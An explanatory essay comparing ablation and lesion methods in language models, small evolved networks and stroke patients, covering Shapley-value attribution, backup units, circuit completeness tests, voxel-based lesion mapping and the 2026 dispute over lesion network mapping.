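For the median unit, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. If the correlations are Spearman's, the usual kind, a value of 0.590 for 156 units means that a typical unit's rank differs by about 41 places between zero and counterfactual ablation, compared with about 19 places between optimal and counterfactual ablation. A researcher who studied only the ten highest-ranked units could therefore study quite different ones depending on the ablation method.

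The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit seems. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the one Wang and colleagues worked out by hand did 29% better than theirs. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than theirs did 84% to 85% better. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the circuit found by hand was nearly as good as its size allows, and that spoofing had made it look poor. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found that a circuit needed more parts to perform well with zero ablation.

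Optimal ablation has weaknesses too. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen value might activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. The method also doesn't count supplying a constant as part of a unit's contribution. Optimal ablation of a massive activation should show almost no damage, because replacing the activation with its mean does little damage and the optimal value can do no more. This result is useful to a researcher who wants to know what information the activation carries, but an engineer who plans to delete it needs the result of zero ablation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) both cite the different effects of setting massive activations to zero and to their mean as evidence that they act as fixed constants.

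Replacing a unit's output with zero is a fairer test in a network trained with dropout, because its later layers have been trained to work when some units output zero. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages redundancy among units, which makes any one unit's function harder to find.

### Controls

Removing random units shows how much damage to expect from any removal of the same size. Qin and colleagues did this 100 times in Llama-3.2-1B, using neurons from an earlier step of the neuron blocks. Removing 100 of them raised the average perplexity only from 17.9 to 18.3, so losing just four neurons would not ordinarily cause the collapse seen after removing the four critical ones. Removing 1,000 raised it to 113, but with a standard deviation of 191. A few of the random sets must have caused most of the increase, so an experimenter who tried only one set could have been badly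 misled.

A random removal used as a control should also match the tested removal in the size of the change it makes. In the study of massive activations, zeroing an equal number of typical-sized activations did no harm. But typical activations are much smaller than massive ones, so zeroing them is a much smaller change. A stricter control would shift ordinary activations by as much as zeroing shifted the massive ones.

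Testing unrelated tasks helps identify general-purpose parts, provided the tasks do not all depend on the same basic ability. Qin and colleagues' seven tests all required the model to write something. A better set would include a test the model could pass without writing, such as assigning a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one. If the damaged model still passed, the removal would have disrupted its ability to write more than its knowledge.

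The experimenter can also restore the removed part. In a network, they can first put back the unit's average output, then its original output. If the average repairs the deficit, the task depended on a constant from that unit. If only the original output repairs it, the task depended on the information that output carried about the input.

An experimenter can let a drug wear off in an animal and check that the ability returns. If it does, permanent damage is an unlikely cause of the deficit, but diaschisis is still possible, because a distant region will also recover when its input returns. The songbirds' recovery after permanent lesions was more informative, because the song came back while Nif was still missing.

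## Removing units in combination

An experimenter who suspects that two units back each other up can remove both and measure the effect. When experimenters have no particular units in mind, there are too many combinations to test them all, so they test a random sample or use an algorithm to search for units that matter together.

### Sampling orders of removal

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in 2004, in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The method estimates each unit's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders, from a random sample of orders:

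1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Measure the intact system's score. Then remove the units one after another in that order, without restoring any, and measure the score after each removal.
3. Credit each unit with the fall in the score when it was removed. If the score rose, the credit is negative.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each unit's credits.

The earlier system of three units works only if C is present with A or B. If the order of removal is B, A, C, removing B changes nothing and removing A stops the system, so A gets a credit of 1 for that order. Removing A alone would not have revealed this contribution, because B would have kept the system working.

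For *n* units and *m* orders, the method needs about *m* × *n* measurements instead of 2ⁿ. The price is a sampling error:

standard error = standard deviation of a unit's credits / √*m*

In the example, A's credit is 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its true value is 0.167. The standard error is 0.037 with 100 sampled orders and 0.012 with 1,000. A unit that matters only in very rare combinations may get no credit in a small sample.

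### The Space Invaders network

Fakhar and Hilgetag used this method on their Space Invaders network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons carry a compressed version of two frames of the game, because a single frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is moving. Six output neurons represent the possible actions. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the network by letting a population of networks gain and lose connections over many generations and keeping the best players.

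The intact network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. It scored 175 when the researchers replaced its input with noise and 129 when they shuffled its weights. It had therefore learned a little about the game.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed one neuron at a time, removing input neuron −1 or −9 did the most harm, and removing neuron 4 or −5 improved the score. Removing neuron 0, which produces the command to do nothing, had almost no effect. They then sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 orders of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations, and the network played 16 games with each. The results of single and combined removals differed most for neuron 0 and the input that excites it.

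| Part | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value from joint removals |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Almost none | Highest of all neurons |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Largest loss of all connections | Highest of all connections |
| Neuron −4 | Not notable | Negative |
| Connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Almost none | Strongly negative |

A simplified version of the network explains the values of the two connections. Suppose the network freezes only when the input from neuron −4 is present and the self-connection is missing. It scores 0 if it freezes and 1 if it plays normally.

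| Order of removal | Credit to the self-connection | Credit to the input from −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-connection, then input | 1 | −1 |
| Input, then self-connection | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | −½ |

Removing the input alone reveals nothing because the self-connection already cancels its effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that this arrangement is wasteful, since evolution could have deleted the input instead of adding a connection to cancel it.

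Neuron 0's own rank is harder to explain. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace it to the self-connection, but removing the neuron should do no damage, because that also removes the harmful input. The intact network performs almost as well without neuron 0, so the neuron's high average must come from networks that had already lost other parts.

Single removals correctly showed that the intact network could do without neuron 0, though Fakhar and Hilgetag call the results of such removals biased. A Shapley value instead measures a unit's average contribution across networks with random damage, most of which would never operate outside the experiment.

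Neither ranking shows how the parts work together, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the interaction between every pair of connections. They calculated the Shapley value of the pair as if it were one unit, then subtracted the value each connection has when the other is removed. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, so to save time they sampled only 100 orders for these estimates. They kept interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. This singled out the self-connection and the input from neuron −4, and recordings of the neurons' activity then showed how these two connections oppose each other.

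The recordings could also have been misleading, because they seemed to confirm the ranking from single removals. The more a single removal changed the correlations between neurons, the further the score fell. The Shapley values had no such relation to the correlations. The correlations and the scores both came from networks with one part missing, so their agreement doesn't show what happens when several parts are missing.

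### Restoring sight with a second lesion

The recovery of the network after a second cut is an example of the Sprague effect, named after James Sprague, who discovered it in cats. In *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior* (1966), Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex from one hemisphere. The cats became blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Physiologists considered this blindness permanent and attributed it to the loss of the cortex. Sprague then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the side opposite the first lesion, and vision returned to the blind half. Cutting the fibres that join the left and right colliculi also restored it.

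Sprague concluded that the colliculus on the side of the first lesion could still guide vision. Losing the cortex had reduced that colliculus's activity, and inhibition from the other colliculus kept it low. Much of the original deficit was therefore a form of diaschisis, which lasted until the second operation removed the inhibition.

*Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* (2002) reports a version of the experiment in which the second lesion was temporary. Three cats had lost the visual areas of one hemisphere. In two of them, researchers cooled one part of the parietal cortex in the other hemisphere, and the cats again turned towards objects almost anywhere in the blind half. Cooling neighbouring cortex did not have this effect. In the third cat, they cooled the upper layers of the opposite colliculus, and the ability to orient returned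 gradually, from the centre of the visual field outwards, as the temperature changed. The cooling did not affect how the cats responded to sounds, so it had not simply made them more alert.

Ciaramitaro, Todd and Rosenquist (1997), in *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli*, showed that removing inhibition from the colliculus could restore orienting. The inhibition probably comes from the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, rather than from the opposite colliculus, which Sprague had thought was the source. Fibres from the substantia nigra pass through one colliculus on their way to inhibit the other, and Sprague's operation had cut them. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, ibotenic acid, which spares passing fibres, did not restore orienting when injected into the opposite colliculus. The third cat in the cooling experiment is a possible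 exception, unless the cold also blocked the nigral fibres.

In both the cats and the network, the first lesion removed a part that counteracted an inhibiting or disruptive influence, and the second removed the influence itself. The network's weights never changed, so the effect does not require relearning. Brains might produce it in other ways, and a network of 19 neurons can't show how common it is in larger systems.

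### Whole outputs and larger networks

In 2025, Dixit and colleagues extended the method from a single score to a network's whole output. The additivity axiom allows each number in the output to have its own Shapley values. If a network produces an image, each unit gets one value per pixel, and these values map the unit's contribution to the image.

They also compared networks trained with and without regularisation, a constraint that discourages needlessly complex solutions, often by penalising large weights. Regularisation concentrated the computation in a few hub units. Removing a randomly chosen unit from such a network will usually do little harm, but removing a hub could do a great deal. Not every kind of regularisation has this effect. Dropout, for example, made the loss of any single neuron almost harmless in the digit networks that Gutknecht and colleagues tested.

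The largest model that Dixit and colleagues tested was Mixtral-8x7B. Its 256 removable blocks are "experts", which are sets of neurons, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. The researchers found experts specific to language. Removing the experts in 1,000 different orders would take about 256,000 measurements, each of which requires running the model on a whole set of test questions.

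### Finding a few important interactions

Researchers can save many measurements if most units don't interact. Let *a* be +1 when unit A is present and −1 when it is missing, and define *b* in the same way for unit B. If A and B are perfect backups for each other, the score is

score = ¾ + ¼*a* + ¼*b* − ¼*ab*

This gives 1 if either unit is present and 0 if both are missing. Any table of scores can be written in this form, with one possible term for every set of units. If only heads A and B mattered in a model with 144 heads, these four numbers would replace a table of 2¹⁴⁴ scores.

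*SPEX* (2025) describes a method for finding the important terms without trying every set. The method was developed to explain which words or parts of an image a model combines, and the paper reports that a small number of interactions often determines the output. With *n* units and *s* important terms that involve at most *d* units each, the amount of calculation grows roughly in proportion to *s* × *d* × *n*.

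A later version, *ProxySPEX* (2025), applies the idea to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used it to choose which heads to remove while the model answered multiple-choice questions about American history, and the model kept more of its accuracy than when they used a method that ignored interactions. Interactions also made up a larger share of the effects in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Removing one head cannot change the output of another in the same layer, so interactions within a layer must arise later, where the model combines or uses the heads' outputs.

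Researchers don't always need to estimate interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. It ablates random groups of heads and fits a separate effect for each head. Because it assumes that only a few heads matter, it can use fewer measurements than there are heads. The researchers used it to look for the five heads that mattered most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the choice by ablating those heads. With 300 measurements across all 1,024 heads, the method did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 measurements on 96 heads. The comparison may be unfair to ProxySPEX, whose developers had used 5,000 measurements for a search of that size.

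The formula for backups shows why such a method can work. When an experimenter removes only A, *b* stays at +1, so the terms ¼*a* and −¼*ab* cancel and the score doesn't change. When the experimenter removes random groups, B is sometimes missing too. If each unit is missing half the time, the average score is 1 with A present and ½ with A missing. This difference shows that A matters, but not whether A is a backup for B or contributes independently.

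### Learning which heads to keep

Another approach adjusts all the heads at once. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0, which ablates the head, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. They froze the model's weights and adjusted the gates until the model predicted the right text as well as possible. This takes only minutes, even in models with billions of parameters.

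A gate might stay at 1 because the head helps or because the head makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. They classed a head as facilitating if its gate stayed high both times, interfering if it stayed low both times, and irrelevant if it followed the push. When they switched heads off in order of these scores, the model got worse without facilitating heads, got better without interfering heads, and stayed about the same without irrelevant ones.

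They repeated the fit ten times from different random starting points. The table shows the share of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that they classed as facilitating.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several different sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Backup would produce this pattern. If either of two heads is enough, the push towards 0 closes one gate and leaves the other open. The starting point can determine which, so neither head is facilitating in every run. Some of the variation may come from imperfect fitting, since a head needs to pass the threshold in only one of ten runs to count in the last column.

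*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a mask that either keeps or fully replaces each head. The researchers altered a model's internal activity at one position in a text and tested whether the model reported a position. They then searched for a fixed number of heads whose combined outputs changed whether it did so. The chosen heads made up 2.8% to 4.2% of the heads in three models. On data held back from the search, these heads changed the reports more than random sets of the same size from the same layers did. To measure how much the joint search helped, the researchers would also need to compare these heads with those that had the largest individual effects.

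### Testing whether a circuit is complete

After finding a candidate circuit, researchers need to check whether it includes everything the model uses. Let *C* be the circuit, *N* the whole model and *K* any set of parts within the circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with GPT-2 small to test two properties. A circuit is faithful if *v*(*C*) is close to *v*(*N*), and complete if *v*(*C* without *K*) is close to *v*(*N* without *K*) for every *K*. They also tested minimality, which requires that for each part of the circuit, there is some *K* whose removal makes that part matter.

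Under the minimality test, a part can belong to a circuit even if removing it alone changes nothing, as long as removing it makes a difference once its backup is gone.

Completeness is the hardest to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets *K*, so researchers can test only a sample, which may leave out the sets that would show the circuit is incomplete. Chen and colleagues therefore use a test that needs less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task.

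They illustrate the difference with a small network whose output is the sum of two parts. One part contributes 1 if A₁ and A₂ are both present, and the other contributes 1 if at least one of A₃ and A₄ is present. The intact network therefore outputs 2.

| Proposed circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the network without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
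| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |

The circuit without A₄ is perfectly faithful, although it lacks a backup. Leaving out A₂ instead removes a part that the network needs, but the circuit still passes the completeness test that takes less computation. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit and uses only one of these tests will leave something out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test detects both gaps. For example, when A₃ is removed from both the
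circuit A₁, A₂, A₃ and the network, the circuit scores 1 but the network still scores 2.

A search can also miss both members of a backup pair. Many methods rank connections by the estimated effect of changing each one alone in the intact model. In this network, A₃ and A₄ each score zero, so they rank the same as parts that do nothing. Suppose a researcher with 144 heads keeps the 20 with the highest single scores and tests all 190 pairs among them. If two heads outside the top 20 are perfect backups for each other, the researcher will never remove them together.

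According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate single effects from gradients miss both members of such pairs. Like one-by-one deletion, methods that learn a mask usually find only one member, in their case because the search rewards small circuits.

### The synergistic core

Some researchers use recordings to look for cooperating units before they remove any. The January 2026 study *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* adapts a method that Luppi and colleagues used on the human brain. They found the most synergy in regions associated with complex thought and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

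The researchers gave language models prompts ranging from grammar corrections to requests for a comforting dialogue. While a model wrote 100 tokens in response, they recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token:

size = √(sum of the squares of the numbers in the output)

For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information persisted from one token to the next. They counted it as synergy if only the two sizes together carried it at both tokens, and as redundancy if either size alone carried it at both. They averaged these amounts over each head's pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks.

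Attention heads in the middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and among the experts of a DeepSeek model. In Pythia-1B it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

In the study described earlier, damaging the most synergistic heads did more harm than damaging random or redundant ones. In the ablation experiment, the researchers compared the ablated model's probabilities for each next token with the intact model's, using the intact model's text for both so that early differences could not build up. In the noise experiment, they added noise to the weights of the chosen heads and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell least when the noise was in the most redundant quarter of heads.

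They also trained half the heads in a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the most synergistic half improved the model more than training a random half or the most redundant half. They found no such difference with ordinary training on worked solutions.

The top-ranked heads may matter for reasons other than their synergy. They are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the comparison also reflects any difference in importance between layers. Random heads from the same layers, as in the introspection study, would be a better control.

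The synergy scores also don't show that the heads affect one another. They are based on the size of each head's output, which reveals little about its content. If one head writes "Mary" and another writes "John" equally strongly, their outputs have the same size. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is a simplification. The scores also measure information about the size of the same two heads' outputs at the next token, not about the model's answer. Two heads could share such information because both read the same residual stream, even if neither affects the other and later layers don't use the output of one of them. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) make the more general point that a unit's activity can differ from its contribution, because the rest of the network transforms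 that activity before it reaches the output.

The researchers could test for causal interaction by comparing single and joint ablations in high-synergy and low-synergy pairs of heads from the same layers. If informational synergy reflects joint necessity, the high-synergy pairs should have larger positive interactions. Fakhar and Hilgetag warn that the "net-synergy" they calculate from removals is a different quantity from the synergy in information theory, so informational synergy may not reflect joint necessity.

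## Inferring function from patients whose lesions were not chosen

A stroke often damages several brain regions at once, so neurologists can study many combinations of damage, but they cannot choose them. The combinations depend largely on which artery was blocked, and regions supplied by the same artery tend to be damaged together across patients. Researchers can therefore credit an ability to a region that contributes nothing to it, because that region is often damaged along with one that does.

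### Testing the brain point by point

The most popular way to compare such patients, according to the guide *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (2023), is voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping. It tests each voxel, a small cube of the brain image, separately. The steps below include the settings that Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) used with scans of 581 stroke patients in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*.

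1. Trace the lesion on each patient's scan, by hand or with a program.
2. Stretch each scan to fit a standard brain, so that a given voxel is roughly the same place in everyone. The voxels were 2 millimetres across.
3. At each voxel, compare patients whose lesion includes it with patients whose lesion does not. The comparison can use test scores or the proportion of patients with a deficit.
4. Correct for the number of tests. With 90,469 voxels and a threshold of 1%, about 900 would pass by chance even if none mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a voxel passes only if chance would produce its result less than once in nine million tests.
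5. Report the surviving cluster of voxels, often by its centre, as the place the ability needs.

The correction reduces the risk of chance findings, but it doesn't help when lesions always damage two places together. In the invented example below, an ability needs both halves of area A, A1 and A2. Area B has no role in the ability, but any blockage that destroys either half of A also destroys B.

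| Damage | Patients | Patients with the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and B | 10 | 10 |
| A2 and B | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 18 | 0 |

Testing each place separately gives these results.

| Place tested | Deficit with damage there | Deficit without damage there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 67 points |
| A2 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 67 points |
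| B | 20 of 22 (91%) | 0 of 18 (0%) | 91 points |

B has the strongest result because every patient with the deficit has damage there, while each half of A is intact in half of those patients. Recruiting ten times as many patients with the same proportions would only make the wrong answer more significant. Yet the data contain the right answer, since the two patients with damage to B alone have no deficit and the rule "damage to A1 or A2" predicts all 40 patients correctly. To find that rule, a researcher has to use a multivariate method, which considers all the places together, rather than a univariate one, which tests each place separately.

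### How far the map shifts

Nobody knows exactly which part of the brain a real patient's lost ability depended on, so Mah and colleagues used real lesions but simulated the deficits. They chose one voxel, gave a deficit to every patient whose lesion included it, and ran the standard analysis. Then they measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the resulting cluster. They repeated this for all 90,469 voxels.

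The average error was 15.7 millimetres (standard deviation 9.15), enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the arteries, with sites in the cortex shifted into the deep white matter and sites in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* (2020) reports errors of similar size in people who had lost language after a stroke, with the largest at the edges of that artery's territory.

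In these single-voxel simulations, the cluster always contained the true site, so reporting the whole cluster would have been imprecise but not wrong. When an ability depends on a larger area, the cluster may not contain the true site, as the example of A and B shows. Mah and colleagues therefore also simulated deficits that followed nine times out of ten when a lesion destroyed at least a fifth of a Brodmann area, a numbered division of the cortex. The average error was 15.9 millimetres, and using the most significant voxel instead of the centre of the cluster reduced it only to 15.2.

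They then simulated a deficit that followed damage to either area 44, in the frontal lobe, or area 39, in the parietal lobe. Other researchers had linked both areas to neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. The analysis placed the deficit mostly outside both areas, centred in the superior temporal gyrus, which an earlier study of real patients had identified as the site of neglect. The simulation shows that two such areas could have produced the published result, but not that areas 39 and 44 are the true sites.

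Mah and colleagues reanalysed the same simulated patients with a support vector machine, a program that learned to distinguish patients with the deficit from those without it, using the damage at all voxels at once. The voxels it weighted most heavily were in the two correct areas. Mah and colleagues warned that the method might fail with more areas and that it needs hundreds or thousands of patients.

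### Why the structure of lesions matters most

In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a letter defending the study, Nachev (2014) argues that the structure of lesions makes multivariate methods necessary even if an ability depends on one region rather than several.

Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) support this with a thought experiment in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*. They imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random. With enough patients, testing each voxel separately would then find the right places, even for an ability with several sites. If the ability needs both sites X and Y, some patients with X intact will have the deficit because they have lost Y. If either site is enough, some patients will have lost X without having the deficit. Both situations weaken the link between X and the deficit but do not shift it to another place. Gajardo-Vidal,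 Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2018) examine regions that researchers miss for this kind of reason in *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses*.

Mah and colleagues simulated a case in which every ability depends on one voxel but lesions follow the arteries. The mapping errors remain however many patients take part. These errors come from neglecting the complexity of lesions, whereas neglecting the complexity of function only makes mapping harder.

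The first half of the thought experiment is too optimistic when two voxels can each do the other's job. If the disease destroyed only one voxel per patient, no patient would lose both, so studying more patients would never reveal what either one does.

Nachev also rejects two common remedies. Correcting for lesion size biases the results against the cortex, because lesions that reach the cortex tend to be larger than those that do not. Dividing the brain into a few large regions hides the error inside the regions without removing it.

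### Four methods and a known answer

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) tested four methods on the same 581 patients, with the brain divided into 41 Brodmann areas. They simulated deficits that depended on each area alone and on 50 pairs of areas. Performance was either normal or impaired in some simulations, and fell gradually as damage increased in others.

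The two univariate methods were correlation, which relates the amount of damage in an area to the score, and group comparison, which is voxel-based mapping applied to whole areas. Both multivariate methods trained a program to predict scores from damage to all areas. One measured how much worse the predictions became when the program had no data on a given area. The other, multi-perturbation analysis, used the program to fill in missing combinations of lesions and then estimated Shapley values.

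The table shows the percentage of areas each method correctly identified as involved or uninvolved. In mutual inhibition, performance is normal when both areas are intact or both are destroyed, much as in the Sprague effect.

| Simulated deficit | Correlation | Group comparison | Prediction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
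| Joint necessity, all-or-nothing | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint necessity, graded | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Backup, all-or-nothing | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Independence, graded | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| Mutual inhibition, all-or-nothing | 41 | 47 | 95 | 95 |
| Mutual inhibition, graded | 23 | 45 | 79 | 94 |

(The paper calls the graded pairs in the sixth row "redundant", but their score is the average of how intact the two areas are, which makes the areas independent.)

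The univariate methods usually found the true areas but wrongly included many others supplied by the same arteries. Correcting for lesion size helped more than Nachev had predicted, at least for all-or-nothing deficits of a single area, where group comparison rose from 48% to 71%. For graded deficits it rose from 46% to 62%, but nearly all the misattribution remained.

The multivariate methods did worst on graded deficits involving two areas, where they assigned small contributions to up to half of the uninvolved areas. By the study's measure, misassigned contributions were 8% to 21% for the multivariate methods and 87% to 89% for the univariate ones. When areas 39 and 44 made graded, independent contributions, the prediction method identified 26% of areas correctly, compared with 29% for group comparison, but it misassigned 10% of contributions, compared with 89%. Ignoring very small contributions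 would improve the multivariate maps, but a researcher with real patients would not know where to set the cutoff.

Some features of the study favoured the multivariate methods. The simulated deficits followed the same 41 boundaries as the analysis, so the study could not detect the error inside large regions that Nachev, one of its authors, had warned about ten years earlier. Zavaglia and colleagues also trained the multivariate methods in two or three ways and kept the most accurate result. If they judged accuracy against the simulated truth, nobody could make that choice with real patients. The results with noise are hard to interpret. For backup pairs with 10% noise, the paper reports both that the prediction method identified every area correctly and that its misplaced credit was 95%.

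In *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, a commentary on the study, Sperber and Umarova (2024) applied a different multivariate method to data from 180 stroke patients. The method searches for a small number of regions that together predict the deficit. They ran it 100 times, each time on 120 of the patients, chosen at random. When they simulated a deficit from one region, the method found that region almost perfectly. When they used the patients' real scores for attention and for copying shapes, the chosen regions varied drastically from run to run.

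They suggest that there may have been too few patients, or that real deficits may depend on more than a few regions. Neighbouring regions may also suffer damage together so often that one can replace another in the prediction. In the example of A and B, only two patients show that B is uninvolved. Without them, "damage to B" would predict the deficit as well as "damage to A1 or A2", and no statistical method could tell from the data which rule describes the cause.

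### Weakness after stroke

Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, applied multi-perturbation analysis to 272 patients six months after a stroke. They divided the brain into 150 regions of grey matter and white-matter pathways, plus one region for the rest of the brain. They scored each patient on whether they had any weakness in the left arm or leg.

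With 151 regions there are about 3 × 10⁴⁵ combinations of damage, and each patient supplies one. Even with far fewer regions, patients cover only some of the combinations. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) used eight regions in each hemisphere, which gives 256 combinations, but had data from only 77 patients for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right. In both studies, researchers trained a program on data from the real patients to predict the scores for the other combinations.

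Toba and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders of removal and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of their patients. They then grouped the regions that contributed least with the rest of the brain and reran the analysis, until the rest of the brain made no significant contribution. The strongest contributions came from three sets of fibres in the right hemisphere: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and the pathway from the cortex through the pons to the cerebellum.

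The result is anatomically plausible, because the corticospinal tract carries motor commands through the internal capsule to the spinal cord. The cortex could still be important, since a small lesion where the fibres converge can disconnect a large part of the motor cortex, while a lesion of the same size in the cortex damages only a small part of it. Because the tract runs through the capsule, the contributions of the tract and the capsule may partly reflect damage to the same fibres.

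The program correctly predicted whether a patient had weakness 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the researchers shuffled the scores. But only 30 of the 272 patients had weakness on the left, so predicting "no weakness" for everyone would have been right 89% of the time. The Shapley values also depend on predictions for brains with most regions destroyed, which are very unlike any in the data.

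### From a place to a network

Lesions in very different places can cause the same symptom. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping to explain this. In *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022) describe it as mapping symptoms "to brain circuits rather than individual brain regions". Researchers locate each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then use functional MRI scans of healthy people at rest, often 1,000 of them, to map the regions where activity rises and falls with activity at that location. Finally, they combine the patients' maps to find regions connected to most of the lesion sites.

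The method is based on the idea that a lesion can disturb distant regions, as in diaschisis. But it does not measure any such disturbance in the patients, because its data on connections come from other people's undamaged brains. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, researchers had used the method in more than 200 studies by early 2026, and at least seven clinical trials relied on such maps. Some of these trials use the maps to choose where to stimulate the brain.

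### The dispute of 2026

Martijn van den Heuvel noticed that the published map for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression, and then found much the same map for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. In January 2026, van den Heuvel and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the similarity to the arithmetic. The healthy scans form a table with one row for each region, which lists its correlations with every other region. In simplified form, the method calculates

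map = average of the rows for the patients' lesions

If the lesions are scattered widely enough, this approaches the average of all the rows, whatever the disorder. Suppose region H correlates at 0.5 with every other region, and all the others correlate with one another at 0.1. Ten patients with one disorder each have a lesion in a different region, and ten patients with another disorder each have a lesion in one of ten other regions. Both maps give H a value of 0.5. The lesioned regions get 0.19, because each correlates perfectly with itself, and the remaining regions get 0.1. H therefore looks central to both disorders.

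Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps, 78 of which significantly resembled the sum of all the rows. For schizophrenia, the correlation was 0.97. On average, each map correlated above 0.6 with 24 of the others. Random lesions gave similar results. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, the correlation with that sum already exceeded 0.62.

Shan Siddiqi and Fox replied in a preprint that the critique had left out specificity tests, which compare the lesions for one symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that the two researchers reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps were specific. The example shows how such a test can help. Suppose another region, K, correlates at 0.3 with the lesioned regions in the first disorder and at 0.1 with those in the second. K ranks below H in the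 first map, but subtracting the second map leaves 0.2 for K and nothing for H.

Van den Heuvel does not think further testing can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same table. His paper had judged specificity tests largely redundant. Lesions from many other disorders average out to the same general pattern, so in his view comparing against them repeats the first test with a different baseline. He and his colleagues also found that nine general features of healthy connectivity explained 93% of the variation in maps for which they had lesion data, and that 70 of 78 such maps did not differ significantly from maps made with random lesions.

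The 93% is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the nine features describe the brain's standard networks, and a map confined to one of those networks could fit these features well and still be specific to a symptom. The comparison with random lesions is harder to rebut, because it directly tests whether the lesions' locations matter. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who has not used the method, told Askham that the critique had not ruled out condition-specific information and that the truth lay "somewhere in between". Fox conceded that the method's developers had never published a clear guide to the analysis.

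*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) added a comparison with random lesions to the method. The researchers moved the lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap, and kept only regions where the real map exceeded the random ones. The map for visual deficits then highlighted the visual cortex and a structure that relays signals from the eyes, the map for amnesia included the hippocampus, and the map for stuttering highlighted the putamen. No regions remained for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions or for artificial lesions.

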